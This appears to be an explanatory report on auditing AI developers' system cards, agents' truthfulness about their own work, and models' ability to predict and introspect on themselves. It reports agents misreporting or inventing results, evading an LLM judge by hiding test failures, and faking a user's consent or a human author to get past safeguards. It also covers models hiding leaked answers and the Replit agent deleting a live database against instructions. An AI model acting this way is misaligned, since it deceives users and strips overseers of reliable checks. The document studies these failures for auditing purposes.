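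Such discoveries can change a card's main conclusions. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It acknowledged that external evaluators had caught the incidents and its internal tests had not. The July review of the Opus 5 section may have been right that the draft matched the internal record, even if that record was incomplete.

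### What a controlled test would add

The reviews, which Anthropic calls "an experimental source of additional assurance", are not a controlled experiment. The cards report no deliberately planted errors, no comparison group and no count of the faults the reviewer missed, so readers cannot tell what share of a draft's serious faults a review found.

The company could use material it already has to measure how well a model detects false statements and omissions in a system card. Staff could take a finished alignment section, change some statements to contradict the internal record, and delete some important facts that the record contains. They would then give the altered draft to a model in a fresh session and calculate the share of false statements and the share of omissions it found. Reviewing an unaltered draft would show how often the model raises false alarms. Employees who had not worked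 on the card could review the same drafts to provide a comparison with the model.

A small test would leave much uncertainty about how many errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer that misses 14% of planted errors would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20 in a 20-error test, because 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

Two separate reviews of the same draft would give a rough estimate of the natural errors that both had missed. If one reviewer finds six real faults, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimate is:

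total faults ≈ 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

Together the reviewers have found eight different faults, so about two remain. The formula assumes that a fault found in one review is no more likely to be found in the other. Two Claude models that miss the same kinds of faults would tend to find the same ones, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of remaining faults too low.

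## Whether AI agents report their own work truthfully

The Claude models that reviewed Anthropic's system cards could compare a draft only with the records that staff and other models had left. AI agents now write many of those records. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and then reports what it did. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic's examples of typical internal use include an agent that ran an evaluation on four snapshots of a model and another that had a bank of safety test prompts translated into six languages.

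A developer's staff may base part of a card or risk report on summaries that such agents produce. If a summary is false, a sentence that accurately restates it will also be false, and an auditor who checks the sentence only against the summary will miss the error.

Suppose an agent runs the March test of the invented hiring tool. Fifty of the applicants are over 55, and the agent reports that the tool agreed with the recruiters on 39 of them, or 78%. But ten of the 50 CVs were unreadable, and the test script counted each blank as an agreement. The correct figure is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. Every document written from the agent's summary will repeat the 78%.

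Researchers documented false reports of this kind before agents did much of this work. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often claimed to have run code, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro, although it had no tool for doing so. It defended such claims when users questioned them. o3 is now several generations old, and its claim to have used a laptop was obviously false. An agent's claim to have run a test is much more believable, because the agent could have run it.

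### Four tests of diligence

In its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported four tests of what it calls diligence, and it repeated the tests for Mythos 5 in June.

In the test of flawed results, the model analyses a small dataset with a few bad data points. It often also receives code that mishandles them, for instance by counting a broken measurement as zero. The model should notice the problem and fix it before reporting a number. Earlier models, especially Opus 4.5, often noticed that the code was questionable and reported the number anyway.

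The test of code summaries uses records of programming sessions in which some tests failed, a requested feature was missing, or the agent made a design decision without approval. The records come from earlier training runs, and Anthropic selected ones in which the original model had misled the user in its final summary. Researchers insert a record into the model's context as if it were the model's own work, then ask for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests are neutral and others begin with praise. None of them asks whether anything went wrong, so the model has to report the problem unprompted.

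Anthropic tests for lazy investigation by building small programs that are easy to misread. For example, one function might silently cap a value that another passes to it. The model has to say what the value will be, which it can get right only by tracing the code through several files.

In the overconfidence test, a user asks for the exact command for a tool the model did not see in training. In one version, the model has no way to look the command up and should admit that it does not know. In the other, the user quotes a colleague's subtly wrong command, which the model should check before confirming.

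Only the code-summary test directly measures whether a model admits to failures in what looks like its own work. The other three tests mostly measure whether the model checks before answering. Checking also matters for documentation, because an agent that hasn't checked can't report accurately.

### Results from May to September 2026

| Test | Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
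| Flawed results | No false numbers | Every flaw identified, less explicitly | Every flaw identified |
| Code summaries that hid failures | 3.7% | 4.6% | Not reported |
| Lazy investigation | All correct | One wrong answer | All correct on a redesigned test |
| Overconfidence, no way to check | Near perfect | Perfect | Not reported |
| Overconfidence, misleading example | Near perfect | Worse than Opus 4.8 | Near perfect |

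The 4.6% figure comes from Digital Applied's company blog post *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which interprets the June card. Anthropic calls the change from Opus 4.8 a small regression.

In May Anthropic described Opus 4.8's rate of misleading code summaries as a roughly 5-fold drop from Mythos Preview and a nearly 17-fold drop from Sonnet 4.6. The 5-fold figure understates the improvement, since the card's own rates are 27.6% for Mythos Preview and 3.7% for Opus 4.8, a drop of about 7.5-fold. The 17-fold figure is roughly right, since Digital Applied gives Sonnet 4.6's rate as 65.2%, about 17.6 times Opus 4.8's. Mythos Preview reviewed the section containing the 5-fold error before publication and reported no false statements, though it had been instructed to ignore minor mistakes.

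Models with perfect scores on flawed results handled the flaws differently. In one example from Anthropic, 2 of the 42 people in a dataset had no recorded age, and the existing code counted them as aged 0. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and told the user how to reverse the change. Mythos 5 treated the zeros as a "convention", kept them in its own calculation and mentioned that they lowered the results. The average age was 35.24 with the zeros and would be 37.0 without them (35.24 × 42 ÷ 40). Mythos 5 was honest with its user, but an employee who copied its average into a table without the caveat would publish a wrong number.

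Anthropic also changed its test of lazy investigation for Opus 5. The model now has to find out why a computing job is failing, and the right decision is always to leave the machines alone, so a model that never acted would score perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 omits all four tests. Three of them could no longer separate good models from better ones, which is a sensible reason to stop reporting them. The code-summary test still could, since models were hiding failures in about 4% of cases, but Anthropic also left it out of the July card.

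Anthropic's automated behavioural audit measures some of the same behaviour. One Claude model puts another through simulated situations (about 3,200 for Opus 5) and scores its conduct. One score covers false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent models, or less often, and was much less likely to omit important information. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

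*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of the May card, raises two objections that apply to these scores. Most of the graders are also Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the model they grade. Models may also recognise tests more often than the card suggests, and could then behave better in them than in ordinary work.

### False reports in everyday work

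For the June card, Anthropic also examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff. Claude searched the transcripts for clear mistakes, including any that a competent employee would not make, and sorted them into groups. Three groups concern false reports:

| What the agent did | Uses | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
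| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, an employee asked an agent to rebuild a revenue report. The agent checked the code and settings without running the program, then told the employee that the work was "verified end-to-end". The employee immediately ran the program, and it failed. The agent then admitted that it had relied on offline checks.

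Another agent monitoring a software release reported that everything looked healthy. It had searched for only one kind of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. After staff identified the incident, the agent underestimated its size by a factor of about 20. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off more than three minutes before it, repeating a second agent's claim without comparing the times.

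A third agent was looking for security flaws in a system that stores passwords and other credentials. It opened a session to test whether two identically named credentials could be confused, did nothing in it, and reported the confusion as a finding. When the user asked for proof, the agent found that the session was empty and explained that "we never looked", although its wording had implied an observation.

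Employees caught all three errors because they ran the program or asked questions. The revenue report failed immediately, but an invented security finding could easily have stayed in a test report if the user had not doubted it.

False reports also occur in sessions that went well. The agent working on the translated safety prompts called its code "verified by tonight's run", although it had changed the code after the run. The statement was outdated rather than invented. An auditor could catch this kind of error by checking whether the code changed after the last test.

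An agent can also falsify the record of who did the work. Anthropic requires two approvals for code written by an agent. One agent, following a note in its own memory files, tried to list a human as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. A permission check blocked the attempt. Auditors who use a version history to tell whether a person or a model wrote something should therefore check who could set the author field.

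Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 once hid evidence of failed tests from an automated checker. The checker, an LLM judge, read the last 400 kilobytes of the agent's record and told it to continue if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided the judge was wrong about some of the failures. It stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough successful output to push the earlier failures out of the part the judge could see. Anthropic describes attempts to get past such judges as very rare, but this case shows why a checker should read the original test results instead of the end of a log that the agent is writing.

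The September card contains no counts from everyday use, but Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "exaggerates the completeness of its work" and often states guesses as facts when they could easily be checked. Monitoring also found a case in which a safeguard required the user's explicit consent before a deletion, and the model invented a quotation from the user to get around it. Anthropic found such attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An auditor may want to verify consent, and in this case the agent's record of it was false.

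### Comparing the tests with everyday use

Mythos 5 hid failures in 4.6% of summaries in the code-summary test and falsely reported work as done or verified in 1.8% of 886 everyday uses. Every test record contains a failure that the model should mention, but many of the everyday uses probably had nothing to disclose, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model is more honest in real work.

Nobody has published how many did, but the effect is easy to calculate:

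| Uses with a failure to disclose | Number of uses | 16 false reports as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 886 | 1.8% |
| Half | 443 | 3.6% |
| A fifth | 177 | 9.0% |
| A tenth | 89 | 18.0% |

If fewer than about 350 of the uses had something to disclose, Mythos 5 hid failures more often in everyday work than in the test. The true number of false reports could also be above 16, because Claude may have missed some when it searched the transcripts.

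The tests are also easier than ordinary work in two ways. The records are short, and Anthropic warns that its tests are less predictive of long sessions, where it thinks Claude is most likely to make these mistakes. The failure is also written in the record, so the model only has to mention it, whereas in the revenue case the agent had omitted a step, which left no error message to notice. But the code-summary test is harder than ordinary work in another way, because Anthropic chose records that had already led one model to mislead its user. Since some of these differences make the test easier and others make it harder, it is better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent's report is false.

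Even a low rate adds up over a long document. If staff write a card from 50 agent summaries and each independently has a 1.8% chance of containing a false claim of completed work, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.982^50 ≈ 0.60, or about 60%

The summaries in one card are probably not fully independent, because the same agent may repeat a mistake. Both a card with no false summaries and a card with several would then be more likely than the formula implies.

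### Leaked answers and a test by an outside body

A model can report its result correctly and still mislead the reader about how it got that result. For the June card, Anthropic gave models problems to solve using its internal systems and left some of the answers where the models might find them. Researchers then looked only at sessions in which a model had seen leaked information. A model that finds the answers has not demonstrated the ability that a benchmark score is supposed to measure.

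Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported the leak without being told to. Even when the instructions asked for leaks to be reported, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of sessions. When the instructions called using leaked information "cheating", every model became less likely to mention the leak. However, the models admitted what they had seen in the vast majority of cases when asked directly afterwards. Auditors may therefore learn more by asking a neutral question after the task than by giving a warning before it.

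A model can do well on the diligence tests and still not tell users when it uses leaked answers. Opus 5 had near-perfect diligence scores, but Anthropic reports that it was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use leaked answers in its coding environment without telling the user.

In tests that Anthropic reproduces in the July card, the UK AI Security Institute gave each model the record of an agent that was already undermining safety research and let the model continue. The institute then measured how often the model's written reasoning disagreed with what it presented as its output. The rate was 1.6% for Opus 5, 2.7% for Opus 4.7, 5.0% for Mythos Preview, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5.

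Mythos 5 therefore did worst of the five models on this test, although it had summarised code much more honestly than Mythos Preview. Sabotaged research is an unusual setting, and a model whose output differs from its reasoning is not always lying. The institute also warns that all the models can distinguish its tests from real use when asked to. Still, the reversal suggests that auditors should not assume a model that reports failed tests honestly will be equally open about other matters. All these results concern Claude models, so they do not show whether other companies' agents report their work more or less accurately.

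### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to answer the follow-up question more reliably. After answering the user as usual, the model receives a separate instruction to write a second text, which OpenAI calls a confession. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession covers how far the model obeyed its instructions, including unstated ones, along with any shortcuts it took and points it was unsure of.

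Training adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score, called a reward. Ordinary training uses a single reward for everything in the answer, so a model that admits to a shortcut may lose points for taking it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes giving one reward for the answer, based on the usual criteria, and a separate one for the confession, based only on its honesty. The confession cannot affect the reward for the answer.

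Suppose a model's answer and its confession are graded separately, for one point each, and the model takes a shortcut that the answer's grader doesn't notice. The model keeps the point for its answer whatever it confesses. It earns a second point if it confesses honestly, but not if it falsely denies the shortcut. If a single grader read both texts, the model could lose the first point by confessing.

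The OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line", except that the model can turn itself in and keep the proceeds. They hypothesize that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

The hypothesis depends on how well the grader can recognise an honest confession. The grader can check an admitted shortcut against the session record. If the model omits a shortcut and the grader misses it too, the false confession earns the full reward. Training could then teach the model to admit only what a grader is likely to find.

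OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all answers, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be 22% (4.4 ÷ 20) if the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half. An auditor therefore also needs to know how often the model misbehaved.

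A confession also cannot include mistakes the model has not detected. The agent that had searched for the wrong error name had concluded the release was healthy, and an honest confession might have repeated that conclusion. It might also have listed the errors the agent had checked for, which would at least have shown the reader where to look.

Agents can also confess to too much. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes confessed in an over-dramatic or distracting way when it was trying to disclose its bad behaviour fully. Anthropic does not consider this harmful, but an auditor with hundreds of agent reports could waste time on trivial admissions and miss a serious one.

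Confession training does not correct the original answer. Under OpenAI's design, a model can still submit a misleading summary, be rewarded for it and confess separately. If staff copy only the summary into a card, readers won't see the confession. Developers that use this method should store each confession with the summary it concerns, and auditors should ask for both.

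## Whether models can predict their own behaviour and abilities

An auditor can check an agent's account of finished work against the record of the session. But there is no record yet to show what a model would do in a new situation or whether it could do a task at all. A model's own answers to these questions would be especially useful if it had privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that outsiders lack. Without it, another model that had studied the first one's behaviour could answer equally well.

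### A comparison that tests for privileged access

A correct self-prediction is weak evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself, because another model might predict the same thing. For example, if a model predicts that it would answer "4" to 2 + 2, another model could easily make the same prediction about it. Researchers therefore train model A on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, train model B on the same examples, and test how well each predicts A's behaviour on new questions. If A does better, the extra accuracy may come from information inside A that was not in the examples.

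Suppose that always guessing a model's most common answer would be right 40% of the time, and that the trained predictors reach these invented accuracies:

| Predictor | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% |

A needs no self-knowledge for the first 40 points of its 60%. The next 10 points require only the examples, since B gets them too. The last 10 points are the evidence for privileged access. If A were simply the better predictor, it would also beat B at predicting B, and the second column shows that it does not.

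Similarity could also explain A's advantage over B. A's habits may be easier for A to learn because they match what it already does, while B has to learn unfamiliar ones. Researchers could check this with a twin of A, built in the same way from different random starting values. If the twin predicted A's behaviour with 59% accuracy, nearly all of A's advantage would come from similarity.

### Models trained to predict themselves

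In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with three OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A typical question quoted the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the text the model would write next. The model had to answer without written reasoning. In a separate session, the researchers gave the model the same start of a sentence to continue and compared its prediction with what it wrote.

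Before training, the models did about as well as someone guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Each model also predicted itself better than the other could:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. A lack of general ability or of examples does not explain this, because GPT-4o was the more capable model and its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

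Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by internally simulating its answer and then extracting the requested detail. That would fit their finding that, even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting how long a response would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would call a story's main character. All of these depend on long outputs, which a model probably cannot simulate in one step.

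The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on a question that matters more to auditors, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks on which self-prediction succeeded have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a response can run the prompt.

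### Untrained models and their knowledge of language

Auditors rarely question a model that has had this training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models that had not had it. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can measure directly which of two sentences it is more likely to produce. The team measured each model's probabilities for pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical, similar to "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and separately asked the model which sentence was better English.

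If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a near-identical model. Some of the 21 models differed only in their random starting values. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were alike, but being the same model gave no additional advantage. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, had the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no correct answer.

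In the grammar experiment, the models judged grammar well, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model can evidently answer from general knowledge of English without reporting its own tendencies. Likewise, a model's sensible answer about how language models handle malware requests may be weak evidence of how that model handles them.

Song and colleagues accept that larger or commercial models might do better. Their result does not contradict Binder's, because training may create an ability that models without that training lack.

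Recent commercial models still make basic mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem, which both solved. When a misleading statement was added to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models were then shown the two versions and asked whether the change would alter their answer, and both said no. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would use at least one function from a list of common ones, but it did so in one of five runs.

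A model can have such weaknesses and still score high accuracy. If it changes its answer in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how far each model beat a fixed guess. On that measure, several smaller models did better than stronger ones at predicting changed answers. Training improved overall scores in three model families, but tests across models gave no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access.

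### The dispute over temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. The operator sets it when running the model, so the training text cannot contain its current value. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models whether their temperature was high or low, in one case after having the model write a sentence about elephants.

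Under one proposed light definition of introspection, a model's self-report qualifies if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. For example, a model might write a sentence and then use it to judge its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A correct answer qualifies because the temperature affected the sentence on which the model based its answer.

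In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone who reads the sentence can make the same inference. They compare the model to a patient who wakes, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep and correctly reports a fever. Under their stricter definition, introspection must reveal internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

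One experiment tested whether models could accurately report their own sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

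All the predictors in that second experiment performed at about chance, so the tie between them is limited evidence about privileged access. If the sentences contain too little information for any predictor, a model predicting itself and an outside predictor will both fail. The result is stronger evidence that these self-reports were unreliable, and inaccurate reports also fail the light definition.

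A self-report that meets only the light definition saves an auditor no work, because another model could read the same text and reach the same conclusion. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict standard to a related ability, control over internal states. A model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score, calculated from its internal activity, that it was supposed to raise. Across four open models, the effects were small and inconsistent.

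Training may help models report internal facts that researchers can check. Some models process each word with only a few of their many specialised subnetworks, called experts. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to name the expert that ranked highest for a given word, where a random guess could have a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Geiping reports that the models learned such tasks, but regards the wider question of introspection as unresolved. Experiments that insert a concept into a model's internal activity address that question more directly.

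### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe habits they acquired in training, even when the training text never mentions those habits. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, then asked the models about themselves. One answer was "The code I write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on open models. In one experiment, the model played a game where it tried to get a user to say a secret word without saying the word itself. The table shows the share of answers that correctly reflected the trained habit under two training methods.

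| Trained habit | Typical question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky lotteries | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% with both |
| Writing insecure code | Is your code secure? | 85% and 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want to hear? | 66% and 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 56% and 68% |

The models may have produced these answers without examining themselves. In the grammar paper, Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary training text links insecure code with descriptions of insecure code, so training a model on one could make it more likely to produce the other. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. This kind of change could affect both what a model does and how it describes itself, without the description depending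 on the behaviour.

Such an answer can still give an auditor a useful lead. But the researchers knew which habit they had trained and asked about it directly. An auditor would have to guess that attitudes to risk were worth asking about. The same difficulty affects attempts to question models with hidden traits.

### Forecasts of success

More often, an auditor wants to know what a model can do. The auditor can ask the model for the probability that it will complete each of many tasks, have it try them, and score the forecasts in two ways. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the results. A well-calibrated model completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. If it completes only 40% of them, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is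 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

In early work on factual questions, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer (2022). According to Binder and colleagues, that study found some evidence that the skill carried over to new kinds of questions, and mixed but generally positive evidence that models were better at judging their own knowledge than other models' knowledge.

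Models' forecasts of their own success on longer tasks have been much too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate session of the same model read the task and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success. Other sessions estimated it after seeing the finished solution.

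| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the task | Estimate after it | Estimate after looking for bugs | Ranking score before the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution did not improve the ranking scores. Telling the model to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered them about equally for good and bad solutions, so its average estimate became more realistic without helping a reader tell which solutions worked. A model could match its average success rate exactly by answering 35% every time, but those answers would be useless for choosing between tasks.

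An auditor checking for dangerous abilities has more reason to worry about a model that wrongly denies an ability than one that wrongly claims it. Wrong denials were less common in this study, but across all models and methods, 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

### A test on unsolved mathematics

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on research problems. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that others or the model had already solved, and some that were badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

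| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The ranking score was 0.71, so the forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing where to start. Of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, the model solved 4 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). But with only nine successes, the true ranking score could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.9. Some of the nine solved problems were also closely linked and yielded to the same argument, so there were fewer than nine independent successes.

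The gap is probably wider because the model chose the problems by its own forecasts, which brings in many problems whose chances it had overestimated and leaves out those it had underestimated. Its overconfidence might be smaller on problems someone else picked. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model had mistaken a plausible first step for a full proof, for example on the problem to which it gave a 90% chance.

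### Whether larger models forecast better

Evidence is mixed on whether larger or more capable models are better at predicting their own behaviour and abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested three model families on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Overconfidence fell steadily in more capable Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT and Llama families. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that larger models were not consistently better at predicting features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse.

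In a more recent comparison, *Blind Spots* (2026), the larger model was less overconfident on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38. All three were two or three points more overconfident on a harder set of tasks. The two small models are similar in size but differ widely in overconfidence, so training probably matters as well as scale.

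Overconfidence can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always forecasts a 90% chance of success but completes half its tasks is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If a later version makes the same forecasts but completes 85% of its tasks, the gap falls to 5 points, although the forecasts are no more informative. Auditors comparing generations of models should therefore look at the ranking score too.

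Experience helped some models more than others. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine paid tasks in a row, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. A model gained a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and was told how each attempt turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline roughly half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. But even Sonnet's stated probabilities of success stayed too high, so its decisions were a better guide to its ability than its estimates.

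### Self-descriptions copied from training text

A model may describe itself correctly just because the description was in its training text. Binder and colleagues give the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true when GPT-4o writes it but probably comes from training examples or the developer's instructions. Another model trained on the same sentence could repeat it and be wrong.

Human writing contains many such descriptions. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem, the model wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way to do. This is probably a confabulation, a plausible self-explanation that was not produced by the process it describes. The account also correctly mentioned the poem's simple rhyme scheme, but any reader could see that from the poem.

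An auditor can test for copying by changing the system without describing the change to the model. In a similar test, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which concerned self-prediction. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly followed the change, but many were wrong or out of date.

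Outdated answers are likely in ordinary use as well. Developers run many of their tests after training a model, so the text it learned from mostly describes earlier models. Developers may also add tools or permissions later. Suppose the invented hiring tool has a chat assistant whose instructions, written in March, say that the tool reads only English CVs. If the provider adds support for French in June and forgets to update the instructions, the assistant will keep giving the old answer.

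### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database although he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

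Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. This would explain why it was wrong about recovery, but not why it ignored the instruction. A single incident gives no error rate, but this one shows that an agent can do as much harm by wrongly saying something is impossible as by overstating its abilities. A user who had believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data.

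Even perfect introspection would not have revealed whether a backup existed, because that depends on Replit's servers, not the model's internal state. Many of an agent's abilities likewise depend on its tools, permissions and surrounding software. To check a model's claim about whether data can be recovered, an auditor should delete a test database and try to restore it.

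## Experiments that change a model's internal state and check its report

Some audit questions concern a model's internal state, such as what goal it is pursuing or why it gave an answer. A self-report on these matters is hard to check because nobody knows the true state beforehand. Researchers have therefore started to change a model's internal activity in a known way and then ask the model what it notices. If the change itself causes a correct answer, that is evidence of introspection.

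### Adding a concept to a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through dozens of layers of calculation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used them for a technique called concept injection. For the concept "bread", it works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations at one layer just before it answers.
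2. The researcher does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model reads the question and answers, a program adds the bread pattern to its activations, multiplied by a chosen strength.
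5. The researcher repeats the conversation with nothing added and compares the answers.

In short:

changed activations = normal activations + strength × (activations for bread − average for other words)

For example, if a model had only two activations, and they were (5, 2) for "bread" and averaged (3, 2) for other words, the pattern for "bread" would be the difference, (2, 0). At strength 4, the program would add four times that pattern, (8, 0). Real models have thousands of activations for each piece of text. The question has the same wording in every run, so it gives the model no information about whether the program added anything.

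Lindsey sets four criteria for a self-report to count as introspective:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model claims knowledge it lacks |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | The model calls itself a transformer only because its training text did |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text it has already written | The model notices that it keeps writing about bread and infers the rest |
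| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state internally before putting it into words | The model begins "I am thinking about" and adds "bread" because that is the likeliest next word |

To meet the third criterion, Lindsey counted a run as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment offers only indirect evidence on the fourth.

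### What the Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. At the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of runs. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 runs with nothing injected. All nine are now several generations old.

The results depended heavily on the injection's strength and layer. Strengths of 2 and 4 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model worked best. The model usually failed to detect weaker injections, and stronger ones dominated its answer. With "dust" injected, for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. When Lindsey injected a concept at a later layer, the model sometimes detected it only after using the word. In one run it denied detecting anything, referred to its "typical amphitheaters", and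 then corrected itself.

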